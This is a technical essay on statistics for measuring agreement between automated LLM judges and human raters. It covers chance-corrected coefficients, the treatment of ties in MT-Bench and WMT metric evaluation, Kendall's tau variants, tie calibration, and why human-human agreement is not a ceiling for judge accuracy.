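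AC1 corrects for chance, but at this prevalence the correction is very small. It sets chance agreement at 0.01 for the silent judge and 0.07 for the working one, so both scores stay close to observed agreement. The correction fails here because it assumes that chance agreement comes from guessing. A judge that labels everything harmless isn't guessing in Gwet's sense, even though its labels don't depend on the answers.

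If 1% of answers deserve a flag, a judge that flags 1% at random would agree with the truth on about 98% of answers, for a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.98. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), which prefers AC1 for comparing a judge with humans, describes an AC1 of 0 as chance-level agreement, just as for kappa. That holds only under AC1's own model of chance, and labels that carry no information can score far above 0. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore warns against comparing AC1 with kappa or describing it with Landis and Koch's verbal bands.

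Other replacements can fail in the same way. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a coefficient called B, which divides the sum of the squared agreement counts, a² + d², by the sum of the products of the raters' totals for each label. They found it more stable than kappa, AC1 and others across a range of tables. In the example here, B is higher for the silent judge (0.99) than for the working one (0.95).

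In the study by Do and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to being the silent judge on two kinds of violation. Its kappa was just below zero on both, but its PABAK would have been 0.96.

### When the question is consistency

The case for AC1 is stronger when the goal isn't to choose a detector. Gwet argues that raters with high sensitivity and specificity should get a high reliability score whether the trait is rare or common, and AC1 gives them one. It also reverses the second paradox in Feinstein and Cicchetti's tables, giving 0.27 to the raters with similar "yes" rates and 0.21 to those with different rates.

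Two raters who each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity agree on 82% of items at any prevalence, provided their errors are independent. In Gwet's calculations, their kappa falls from 0.64 at 50% prevalence to 0.07 at 1%, while AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.78. Someone who wants to know whether a second annotator would reproduce most of a dataset's labels could easily take a kappa of 0.07 to mean that the labels are nearly random. AC1 would not give that impression, and neither would PABAK, which is 0.64 at every prevalence.

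AC1 is limited because, when positives are rare, it depends almost entirely on how the raters classify negatives. In the same calculations, AC1 at 1% prevalence stays at 0.78 when both raters' sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%. It is also 0.78 when there are no positives at all.

Several later papers support their use of AC1 by citing *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013). Gwet co-authored the study, which covers personality-disorder diagnoses in 67 patients. Such a comparison can show how far two coefficients differ on the same diagnoses, but not which is better, because that depends on what the reader wants to know.

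*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of the proper use of AC1. Three annotators decided whether each of 100 questions from Danish citizenship and residence tests was culturally sensitive, meaning roughly that it called for local or cultural knowledge. Of their 300 labels, 277 were "culturally sensitive". The annotators were unanimous on 84 questions, and pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.51, but AC1 was 0.88.

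As a description of how reproducible these labels are overall, 0.88 gives a fairer impression than 0.25. The average agreement of 89% is more direct still, since it requires no model of chance. But kappa reflects a real weakness in the rare label. The published counts imply that 18 questions were called culturally neutral by at least one annotator, and only two of those by all three. When one annotator chose "neutral", another agreed only about 30% of the time.

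This weakness matters when we evaluate a judge. Thellmann and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 matched the majority label on 92% of the Danish questions. Their published error counts give an AC1 of 0.91, slightly above the 0.88 among the annotators. But the majority had called only three questions neutral, and GPT-5.2 got all three wrong. It also called five sensitive questions neutral. Its balanced accuracy was 0.47, and kappa was −0.04. Three questions are too few to estimate how often GPT-5.2 recognizes neutral ones, but a reader who saw only the AC1 of 0.91 would not know there was a problem.

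### Rating scales where nearly every score is the top one

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense on a scale from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, counts larger gaps more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (sum of wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that one rater scored *i* and the other scored *j*. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the raters kept their own score frequencies but scored independently. The weight wᵢⱼ is the gap between the two scores (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). A disagreement between 1 and 5 therefore counts 4 times as much as one between 4 and 5 under linear weights, and 16 times as much under quadratic weights. With only two categories, such as "harmful" and "harmless", weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa, so weighting can't help.

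Weighted kappa also doesn't help much when raters use only the top of a scale. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two experts in tax law scored a language model's structured extracts from Italian tax judgments. The experts had 28 legal issues in common, and most of their scores were 4 or 5. For the form of the model's summaries, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa was −0.11, but AC2, a version of AC1 with partial credit for near misses, was 0.98.

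The experts' average scores, 4.86 and 4.93, explain the gap. One expert must have given a 4 to four summaries and the other to two, and each must have given a 5 to all the rest. Their exact agreement was 78.6%, so they differed on six summaries and never gave a 4 to the same one. Every disagreement was therefore a single point, which is why linear and quadratic weights gave the same kappa. AC2 with quadratic weights gives 15/16 of full credit for a one-point disagreement, so it stayed near 1.

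Piccioli and colleagues consider AC2 the more faithful picture. It is, if the claim is that both experts thought the summaries were well written, but it doesn't show that the experts can tell a better summary from a slightly worse one. A program that gave every summary a 5 without reading it would match the first expert exactly on 24 of the 28, compared with 22 for the second expert. Its AC2 would be 0.99. By this measure, the program would be a better substitute for the first expert than the second expert, who has a doctorate in the same field.

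Weighted kappa would be 0 for that program, which is more informative, but its value for the two experts is very unstable. If the second expert had given just one of their two 4s to a summary that the first expert had also marked down, kappa would have been 0.26 instead of −0.11. Both experts always gave a 5 for the outcome of each issue, so kappa was undefined and AC2 was 1.00.

AC2 and quadratic weighted kappa also rank the scores differently by reliability. The experts agreed least often on whether the model had stated an issue at the right level of generality, with identical scores for 64.3% of issues and an AC2 of 0.93, the lowest in the study. Yet the weighted kappa for generality was 0.48, well above the −0.11 for form. The experts differed more on generality, but they also agreed somewhat on which issues the model had stated badly. Researchers need a sample with some clearly worse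 outputs to find out whether a judge can make such distinctions.

### When human labels can stand in for the truth

Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy because many developers use judges to compare how often different models misbehave. Suppose that a share *x* of a model's answers is harmful. The judge flags the harmful answers it catches and the harmless ones it gets wrong, so the share it flags is

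y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

If two models' true rates differ by Δx, their flagged shares differ by J × Δx. For models with 1% and 3% harmful answers, the judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity flags 5.9% and 7.7%. Both rates are much too high, but the 1.8-point difference between them is 90% of the true 2-point difference. The silent judge flags 0% for both models.

One of their examples has 83 violations in 1,000 responses. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, with 0.81 against 0.75. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75% of them, against 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

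The simulation drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, and harm rates from 1% to 50%. Real candidates are usually better than that, and harm is often rarer. In those conditions, the noise from false alarms is important, and J doesn't account for it. The earlier judge with 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a J of only 0.49, compared with 0.90 for the judge with 95% on both. But at 1% prevalence, the first judge flags 1.5% of answers instead of 5.9%, and its number of flags varies about half as much from sample to sample. The two judges would therefore detect a small difference between models about equally well. Balanced accuracy is also the wrong guide to reviewers' workload, because the judge that scores 0.95 is wrong in five of every six flags there.

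Collot and colleagues explicitly assume that the reference labels are true, and argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. The assumption is safe when someone planted the faults or a test can confirm them. It is also reasonable for human labels if human errors are much rarer than the category the judge has to find.

That condition is hard to meet when harms are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and that human raters label all 100 as harmful but also mislabel 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 99 answers. A perfect judge would flag only the 100. Its sensitivity measured against the human labels would be 100 out of 199, or 50%, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.75. If half of the 10,000 answers were harmful, the same 1% error rate would reduce its sensitivity only to 99%. In both cases, a judge that shared the humans' mistakes would score higher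 than the perfect one.

When the human labels are too uncertain to count as truth, positive and negative agreement are a better choice. They use the same counts without implying that every disagreement is the judge's error.

### What each coefficient keeps and discards

| Coefficient | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| **PABAK** | How often the labels match | Which labels match |
| **AC1 and AC2** | How often the labels match, with a larger deduction when they are evenly split | Whether the raters match on rare labels more often than random labelling would |
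| **Kappa and alpha** | How far agreement exceeds what the label frequencies predict | How often the labels match, and whether the errors are misses or false alarms |
| **Weighted kappa** | The same as kappa, plus the size of each gap | Which rater is harsher |
| **Positive and negative agreement** | How well the raters agree on each label | Which rater gave the unmatched labels |
| **Balanced accuracy and J** | The average success rate on the two labels | Prevalence, and the split between misses and false alarms |

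With two categories, every coefficient is calculated from the same four counts, but no single coefficient is enough to recover them. A reader who has all four can calculate any coefficient and check what matters for a particular use, such as how many harmful answers got through. Sensitivity and specificity are almost as useful if the report also gives the number of items with each reference label, because the reader can then work out the counts. The counts are worth reporting even alongside a preferred coefficient. The study of literature screening uses AC1 for agreement but also reports how many relevant papers each model wrongly excluded, because two models with similar F1 scores can differ widely in what they miss.

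Thellmann and colleagues published the full table for their 500 questions in five languages. GPT-5.2 correctly labelled 307 culturally sensitive questions and 146 neutral ones, called 12 sensitive questions neutral, and called 35 neutral questions sensitive. These counts give a kappa of 0.79, a PABAK of 0.81, an AC1 of 0.83 and a balanced accuracy of 0.88. The choice of coefficient makes little difference when both labels are this common. But neither these figures nor the pooled table shows that GPT-5.2 got every neutral Danish question wrong. We know this only because the researchers also listed the errors by language.

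## How should ties be counted?

Raters comparing two answers often find them equally good, so researchers have to decide how to count ties before they can fill in the table of labels that every coefficient so far requires. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, human annotators preferred one of the two versions in only 2,990 of 4,270 comparisons. Researchers can leave out the other 30%, or keep them and check whether the judge also called a tie. This choice can change which of two judges looks better.

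### Two judges, five scores

Suppose a human compares 100 pairs of answers, calls 40 of them ties, and has a preference on the other 60. Judge A never calls a tie, and it picks the human's choice on 54 of those 60 pairs. Judge B calls a tie on 30 of the human's 40 ties, but also on 12 of the 60 pairs. It picks the human's choice on 42 of the remaining 48.

| Convention | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
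| **Drop pairs that either side tied** | 54 / 60 = 90% | 42 / 48 = 87.5% |
| **Drop only pairs that the human tied** | 54 / 60 = 90% | 42 / 60 = 70% |
| **Drop the human's ties, give half credit for the judge's** | 54 / 60 = 90% | (42 + 6) / 60 = 80% |
| **Count a tie as a third category** | 54 / 100 = 54% | (42 + 30) / 100 = 72% |
| **Third category, with half credit when only one side ties** | (54 + 20) / 100 = 74% | (72 + 11) / 100 = 83% |

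Judge A leads whenever we drop the human's ties, but judge B leads whenever we keep them. Each judge picks the human's rejected answer on exactly six pairs, so the difference between them comes entirely from ties.

Agreement calculated without tied pairs measures how often the judge and the human pick the same winner when both pick one, but not how often both pick one. A judge could score 100% by calling every pair a tie except the ten most obvious. Dropping ties also means the judges are scored on different pairs, and the 12 that judge B called ties may be the hardest.

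If we drop only the pairs the human called ties, both judges are scored on the same 60 pairs. But judge A is then not penalized for naming a winner on 40 pairs where the human saw none. Counting ties as a third category does penalize this, although it penalizes a missed tie as much as a reversed preference. Giving half credit for a missed tie reduces that penalty.

The right convention depends on what the judge is for. A team that uses it to pick which of two answers to show a user can ignore human ties, since either answer will do. If the judge ties, the team has to pick at random, which is right half the time. Scoring the judge only on the 60 pairs where the human had a clear preference, with half credit when the judge ties, matches this use, and judge A does better by that measure. If the judge has to replace a rater who is allowed to call ties, counting ties as a third category makes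 more sense, and judge B does better.

Ties also affect comparisons between whole systems. A chatbot that wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20 has a win rate of 62.5% if ties are dropped, but 60% if each tie counts as half a win. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined ties on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Ties were most common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21.1% among the closest pairs. Dropping them removes some of the evidence that two models are close, and the paper calls the resulting estimates optimistic.

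### Judges that rarely tie and scores that often do

In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 behaved much like judge A, calling a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. It matched 2,298 of the users' clear preferences and reversed 1,102. Another method, which scores replies by the key facts they contain, matched 1,862 and reversed 817. The fact-based method agrees with users slightly more often if we drop all ties (69.5% to 67.6%), but GPT-4.1 does better if we drop only the users' ties, because it matched 436 more of the same set of preferences.

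Other judges tie often because they score each answer separately on a coarse scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Its separate scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of responses. When the researchers showed it both responses and asked which was better, it tied on only 3.9%, and their measure of how well it decides between two responses rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. If that measure settles ties by coin toss, dropping ties would have hidden most of this improvement, because the separate scores were right on about 76% of untied pairs and the direct comparisons on about 82%.

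Correcting for chance doesn't remove the problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot replies, compared eight judges that could answer A, B or tie. The judges differed greatly in how often they answered tie, and this affected both their raw agreement and their kappas.

### MT-Bench with the ties put back

The best-known figures for agreement between automated judges and humans leave out ties. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of replies that six chatbots gave to 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 judged the same replies in two ways. As a pairwise judge, it saw both replies and named a winner or a tie. As a single-answer judge, it scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers turned the scores into wins and ties.

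| | First turn, ties dropped | First turn, ties included | Second turn, ties dropped | Second turn, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairwise GPT-4 and human** | 85% | 66% | 85% | 66% |
| **Single-answer GPT-4 and human** | 85% | 60% | 84% | 59% |
| **Two humans** | 81% | 63% | 82% | 67% |

Without ties, both GPT-4 judges agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other. With ties, the single-answer judge's agreement with humans is three points lower than agreement between humans in the first turn and eight points lower in the second. The pairwise judge's agreement is three points higher in the first turn and one point lower in the second, which is roughly level. The claim that GPT-4 matched human agreement therefore holds for the pairwise judge but not for the single-answer judge. Yet Zheng and colleagues used the single-answer judge to produce MT-Bench scores because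 it was simpler and easier to scale.

The four-point lead, 85% to 81%, is not strong evidence. Its standard error would be about two points if the comparisons were independent, and is probably larger because many of them share a question or a rater. The eight-point deficit is harder to attribute to chance.

Including ties is fair only if human ties carry some information, which the published counts allow us to check roughly. Of the first-turn cases where at least one of two humans called a tie, both did in about 27%. If they had called ties independently at the same rate, the figure would have been about 12%, so human ties are noisy but carry some information. By the same measure, two humans shared about 36% of their ties in the second turn. The pairwise judge and a human shared about 32% in the first turn and 30% in the second, while the single-answer judge and a human shared 26% and 21%.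 The single-answer judge therefore agreed with a human on ties about as often as another human did in the first turn, but clearly less often in the second.

GPT-4, the pairwise judge, had different reasons to tie than the human raters did. It saw each pair of replies twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers recorded a tie if it preferred a different reply the second time. Some of its ties therefore did not mean that it had judged the replies equally good. The humans saw each pair in one order and were told to use the tie button "sparsely", an instruction that GPT-4's prompt did not include.

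Dropping ties also removes the pairs on which a judge contradicted itself. In a test on deliberately similar replies, GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever reply came first 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Yet with ties excluded, their agreement with Chatbot Arena votes was similar, at 87% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. Claude's figure covers only 1,475 of 3,062 votes, compared with 1,944 of 3,066 for GPT-4. With ties included, agreement was 64% for GPT-4 and 53% for Claude.

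Including ties can also inflate agreement. If researchers show each pair of replies in both orders and record inconsistent verdicts as ties, they will record a tie on every pair for a judge that always prefers the first reply. That judge will then match every human tie, regardless of the replies' content. Researchers can prevent this by counting inconsistent verdicts separately from declared ties.

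Later papers have used the MT-Bench figures as a human standard for other tasks. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests models that give emotional support, found 69% agreement between judge and humans with ties and 77% without. The 77% is lower than the 81% agreement between humans on MT-Bench, but the 69% is higher than both MT-Bench figures for human agreement with ties. Neither comparison is very informative, because the raters, the task and the frequency of ties all differed.

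### The "kappa deflation" result

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51, a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The researchers call this gap "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell answers apart.

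Their explanation doesn't fit the numbers. They describe MT-Bench's labels as balanced between A, B and tie, which would put chance agreement at about one third, and they state that 85% agreement then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. But the formula gives

(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

With chance agreement at one third, kappa is always lower than agreement by half the disagreement rate, or 7.5 points here. A kappa of 0.48 with 85% agreement would require chance agreement of 71%. For that, both raters would have to favor the same label and each use it for more than 80% of pairs, so the labels would be far from balanced.

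A more likely explanation is that the two statistics cover different sets of pairs. Norman and colleagues say their agreement figure leaves out pairs that the human rated as ties. They don't describe excluding these pairs from kappa, and they treat the labels as three categories, so kappa appears to include ties. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies that the judge and the human agree on about 65% of all pairs. This is close to the 66% that Zheng's team found for the pairwise judge with ties included. If so, including ties accounts for about 20 of the 37 points between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17.

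Even a modest share of ties can produce such a gap. Suppose a judge never ties, picks the human's choice on 85% of untied pairs and chooses each side equally often. If the human ties on 19% of pairs, kappa is 0.48 over all pairs and 0.70 over untied pairs. For judge A in the earlier example, with preferences split evenly between the two sides, kappa is 0.34 with ties and 0.80 without. Comparing judge A's 90% agreement on untied pairs with the kappa of 0.34 would suggest a "deflation" of 56 points, but the gap is only 10 points when both statistics cover only untied pairs.

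The results on RewardBench, one of the other benchmarks, support this explanation. Its human labels are binary and roughly balanced, with no ties, so chance agreement should be about one half and the gap should roughly equal the error rate. The judges' average error rate there was 8.8%, and the average gap was 10.2 points. On MT-Bench, the average error rate was 17%, but the gap was 38.6 points. Feinstein and Cicchetti's tables showed that balanced labels lower chance agreement, but Norman and colleagues attribute the larger gap to balanced labels because they believe balance raises it.

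The reported kappas may still fairly describe how poorly judges match humans once ties count. They also rank the judges differently. Claude Sonnet 4 came sixth of the 21 judges by agreement but thirteenth by kappa, as we would expect of a judge that seldom ties. But we cannot conclude that correcting for chance alone turns 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.48.

The 85% in Norman and colleagues' study isn't quite the same statistic as the 85% in Zheng's study, which they cite as their model. Zheng's team dropped pairs that either the human or the judge called a tie. Norman's team dropped only the pairs that the human called a tie, so they counted a judge's tie on any other pair as an error.

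### Kendall's tau

When the judge and the human both give scores, researchers often compare how the two rank pairs of outputs, usually with Kendall's tau. A pair is concordant if both score the same output higher, and discordant if they score different ones higher. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

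Versions of tau differ in how they treat ties. Most of the work on this comes from machine translation, where automated evaluators are called metrics and an annual conference, WMT, has long compared them with human raters. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists the versions that WMT has used. In the table, C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, H is the number tied only by the human, M is the number tied only by the metric, and S is the number tied by both. For judge A, C = 54, D = 6 and H = 40. For judge B, C = 42, D = 6, H = 10, M = 12 and S = 30.

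| Statistic | Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tau-b** | (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + M)) | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| **WMT's 2010 version** | (C − D − M) / (C + D + M) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| **WMT's 2013 version** | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| **WMT's 2014 version** | (C − D) / (C + D + M) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Pairwise accuracy with ties** | (C + S) / (C + D + H + M + S) | 0.54 | 0.72 |

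The three WMT versions are the conventions from the earlier table on a different scale. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 converts judge B's 70%, 87.5% and 80% to 0.40, 0.75 and 0.60. All three versions ignore pairs that the human tied. Tau-b takes those pairs into account but gives no credit for shared ties, so judge B gains nothing from its 30 correct ties.

Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that a human scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gives different scores to the translations in six pairs that the human tied. All three WMT versions of Kendall's tau give the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first only 0.78. Tau-b rates them almost equally, at 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second.

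Tau-b is also undefined for a sentence if a metric gives all its translations the same score, and WMT's procedure left such sentences out of the average. A metric could therefore improve its result by giving equal scores whenever the translations were hard to rank. Rounding the scores of a metric called Metric-X into a few broad bands sharply raised its average tau-b, but over fewer sentences. Leaving sentences out also affected real rankings. MaTESe, which counts translation errors, beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296.

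WMT's 2010 version has the opposite fault, because it counts a metric's ties as discordant pairs. MaTESe scored −0.459 on it, but would have scored about 0.15 if its ties had been broken at random. Breaking ties at random only adds noise to a metric's scores, so a statistic that rises as a result can't be a good guide to quality.

These faults became more serious as translations improved and language models began to grade them. In WMT's 2022 English–German data, experts gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs, usually because neither contained an error. GPT-4, prompted to score translations, gave both the same score in 69.6% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for Metric-X. Deutsch and colleagues argue that the human ties should count because the scores are based on specific errors marked by expert translators and are more reliable than older crowdsourced ratings. That argument is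 weaker for MT-Bench, where raters often disagreed about ties.

### Tie calibration

Deutsch and colleagues recommend pairwise accuracy with ties, which is the share of pairs where the metric and the human give the same winner or both give a tie. But a metric that gives scores like 0.8134 almost never produces an exact tie, so it would be marked wrong on nearly every pair that the human tied.

Tie calibration solves this by treating two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. The procedure lists the differences between the metric's scores for all pairs, tries each as ε, and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. For Metric-X, the best threshold was 0.04. For GPT-4, which scored on a wider scale, it was 4 points.

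The 2022 rankings depended heavily on the statistic. Among 18 metrics, GPT-4 came first by tau-b, fifteenth by WMT's 2010 version of tau and sixth by calibrated accuracy. The calibrated scores were close together. The best metric scored 0.605, and a dummy metric that calls every pair a tie scored 0.534. We can therefore learn little from an accuracy of 0.55 unless we know how often the humans tied.

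The threshold also depends on the dataset. Deutsch and colleagues chose it on one year's data and applied it to another year's. This worked fairly well for English–German but badly for Chinese–English, where the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%. They defend choosing the threshold on the test data because every metric gets the same advantage. This is reasonable for ranking metrics, but less so for showing that one judge is as good as human raters, because the humans get no such tuning. In that case, researchers should set the threshold on separate data with a similar share of ties.

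Calibrated ties can also be inconsistent. With a threshold of 1, scores of 1 and 2 are tied, and so are 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 are not. Calibration also requires scores, so it wouldn't work for a judge like A that only names a winner.

ReFigBench treats a pair as tied when the judge's two scores differ by less than two points. This threshold is based on how the judge's agreement with humans changed with the size of the margin. On pairs where humans had a preference, the judge picked the same side 72.4% of the time overall. Agreement was close to 50% when its scores were less than two points apart, and 87% when they differed by more than ten.

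Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge's errors come from ties. Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting results for ties and rankings separately. Judge B found 75% of the human's ties, and 71% of the ties it called were correct. Judge A found none of them. When the human had a clear preference, Judge A ranked the pair correctly 90% of the time, compared with 70% for Judge B. These figures show the trade-off but not which judge is better.

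### What translation researchers adopted

WMT replaced Kendall's tau with calibrated pairwise accuracy in 2023 for scoring individual translations. It still used that statistic in 2025, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*.

Exact ties between whole translation systems are rare, but near-ties are common. For comparing systems, WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy in 2024, which *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation* (2024) proposed. For each pair of systems, the method calculates a p-value for one being better than the other, once from the human scores and once from the metric's. The closer the two p-values are, the more credit the metric gets. If they are 0.45 and 0.55, ordinary pairwise accuracy may count the metric as wrong, but soft pairwise accuracy gives it 0.9 out of 1. In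 2025, soft pairwise accuracy separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, while the ordinary version separated them into 10.

The 2025 results also show how much the calibrated accuracy of always calling a tie can vary between datasets. One baseline saw only the source text, so it gave every translation of a passage the same score. Its accuracy averaged 0.193, which implies that humans tied on about 19% of pairs. An accuracy of 0.50 would therefore be far better than always calling a tie in 2025, but worse than doing so on the 2022 English–German data. GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 on individual translations, below simple methods that measure overlap with a reference translation, but its score of 0.849 on whole systems was the highest.

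IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a similar competition for spoken language, uses soft pairwise accuracy for systems but still uses tau-b for individual translations. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) proposes a measure that needs no threshold. For each pair of translations of the same text, it takes the difference between the two human scores and the difference between the two metric scores, and then calculates the correlation between these differences. A human tie is a difference of zero, so a metric loses very little if it gives the tied translations almost equal scores.

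In 2026, WMT added a task in which a metric classifies a single translation as error-free or not. WMT scores the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels. Most human ties in the 2022 data were between two flawless translations, and this task directly tests whether a metric can recognize such translations.

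## How far can agreement with humans go?

An automated judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. This happens when each question has a right answer, people miss it at random, and the judge makes fewer mistakes than they do. If two people agree on only 82% of answers, for example, such a judge would agree with each of them on more than 82%. Most researchers compare a judge's agreement figure with human–human agreement, and many treat human–human agreement as the highest value a judge could reach, which is wrong under these conditions.

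### Humans with 10% error

Suppose human raters label answers "faulty" or "sound", and each rater has an independent 10% chance of mislabeling any answer. Two raters agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so they agree 82% of the time. A perfect automated evaluator agrees with a rater whenever the rater is right, which is 90% of the time.

More generally, if the judge is right with probability *a* and the human with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, then

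agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If human labels are correct 90% of the time (*q* = 0.9), a judge that errs on 5% of answers agrees with a human 86% of the time, and one that errs on 10% agrees 82% of the time. The second judge is as accurate as one human, so 82% is also the rate at which two humans agree with each other. Even a judge that makes no errors would agree with a human only 90% of the time, because the other 10% of human labels are wrong.

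When human raters are noisier, a judge's agreement with them can exceed their agreement with each other by more. If each rater errs on 20% of answers, two raters agree with each other 68% of the time, but a perfect judge agrees with each of them 80% of the time.

The same holds for kappa. If half the answers are faulty and humans err on 10%, kappa is 0.64 between two humans and 0.80 between a human and a perfect judge. On Landis and Koch's scale, the perfect judge's agreement is "substantial", just short of "almost perfect".

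### Why people believed in the ceiling

In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) trained classifiers to label tweets as negative, neutral or positive, using over 1.6 million labelled tweets in 13 European languages. Their main hypothesis was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Some of their results fit this hypothesis. As the Polish classifier was trained on more tweets, its alpha against the human labels rose to 0.536 and then levelled off, just below the alpha of 0.571 between annotators. The Slovenian classifier peaked at 0.459, compared with 0.485 between annotators.

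In other datasets, the classifier did better than the annotators. Its alpha on Bulgarian tweets was 0.378, against 0.367 between annotators, and it also slightly exceeded the annotators' 0.438 on tweets about Dow Jones stocks. Mozetič and colleagues argue that human agreement below about 0.4 is too low to indicate how difficult a task is. This is a reasonable warning about poor labels, but it excludes cases we would expect under the 10% model, because noisy annotators are the easiest to beat. The Polish result shows that more data had stopped helping this classifier, but a better classifier might not have stopped at the same level.

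*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested the idea with simulations. Each item was a single number, and annotators were more likely to label higher numbers positive. We can think of items above zero as truly positive, with annotators making more mistakes near zero. Two simulated annotators each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learned from their labels. Both annotators and the model then labelled the same 100 new items.

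Over 100 repetitions, the average kappa between annotators was 0.16, while the model's kappa with the annotators was about 0.35. Even a model that used the exact probability of each label could not have averaged much more than 0.35. The model had therefore nearly reached the maximum for this setup, which was about twice the kappa between annotators.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds for calling an item positive, and had them use a second number that the model couldn't see. They also tried models that chose labels at random according to their estimated probabilities, instead of always choosing the likelier label. The model beat human–human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations of these settings. In all eight exceptions, it lacked information that the annotators had, and in seven it also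 chose labels at random.

The model's lead grew when the annotators used different thresholds. If one annotator is strict and the other lenient, a model trained on both learns a compromise that is closer to each annotator than they are to each other.

These simulations are very simple, but a single counterexample is enough to show that human–human agreement is not a strict limit. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier survey that found 20 real systems, in six papers, that had beaten human–human agreement. They suggest that people kept believing in the limit partly because most older models performed too poorly to reach it. Human–human agreement does still predict how well a model will do, with a correlation of 0.48 between the two across their first set of simulations.

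Mistaking human–human agreement for an upper limit can lead researchers to replace ratings that are still useful. Richie and colleagues describe researchers who collected a new set of word-similarity ratings partly because models had reached human–human agreement on the older sets. If that agreement was not a limit, the older ratings could still have shown which models were better.

### Fair and unfair comparisons

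The 10% model also shows how large an advantage a judge gets when researchers compare it with a majority vote but compare the humans with each other. The study of scientific laws had a similar mismatch.

If three humans each err on 10% of answers, their majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

A judge that also errs on 10% of answers agrees with this majority 88% of the time (0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028). That is higher than the 82% agreement between humans, so the judge seems better than they are, although it is no more accurate than any of them. Even a judge that errs on 16% of answers agrees with the majority about as often as two humans agree with each other.

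The table gives the agreement of four judges with three different references, all based on humans with 10% error.

| Reference | Coin toss | Judge with 16% error | Judge with 10% error | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One human** | 50% | 77% | 82% | 90% |
| **Majority of three humans** | 50% | 82% | 88% | 97% |
| **At least one of three humans** | 64% | 88% | 93% | 99.9% |

Figures in the same row show which judge is better, but comparing figures from different rows can make the worse judge look better. For example, the judge with 16% error scores 88% when it only has to match any one of three humans, while the more accurate judge scores 82% against a single human.

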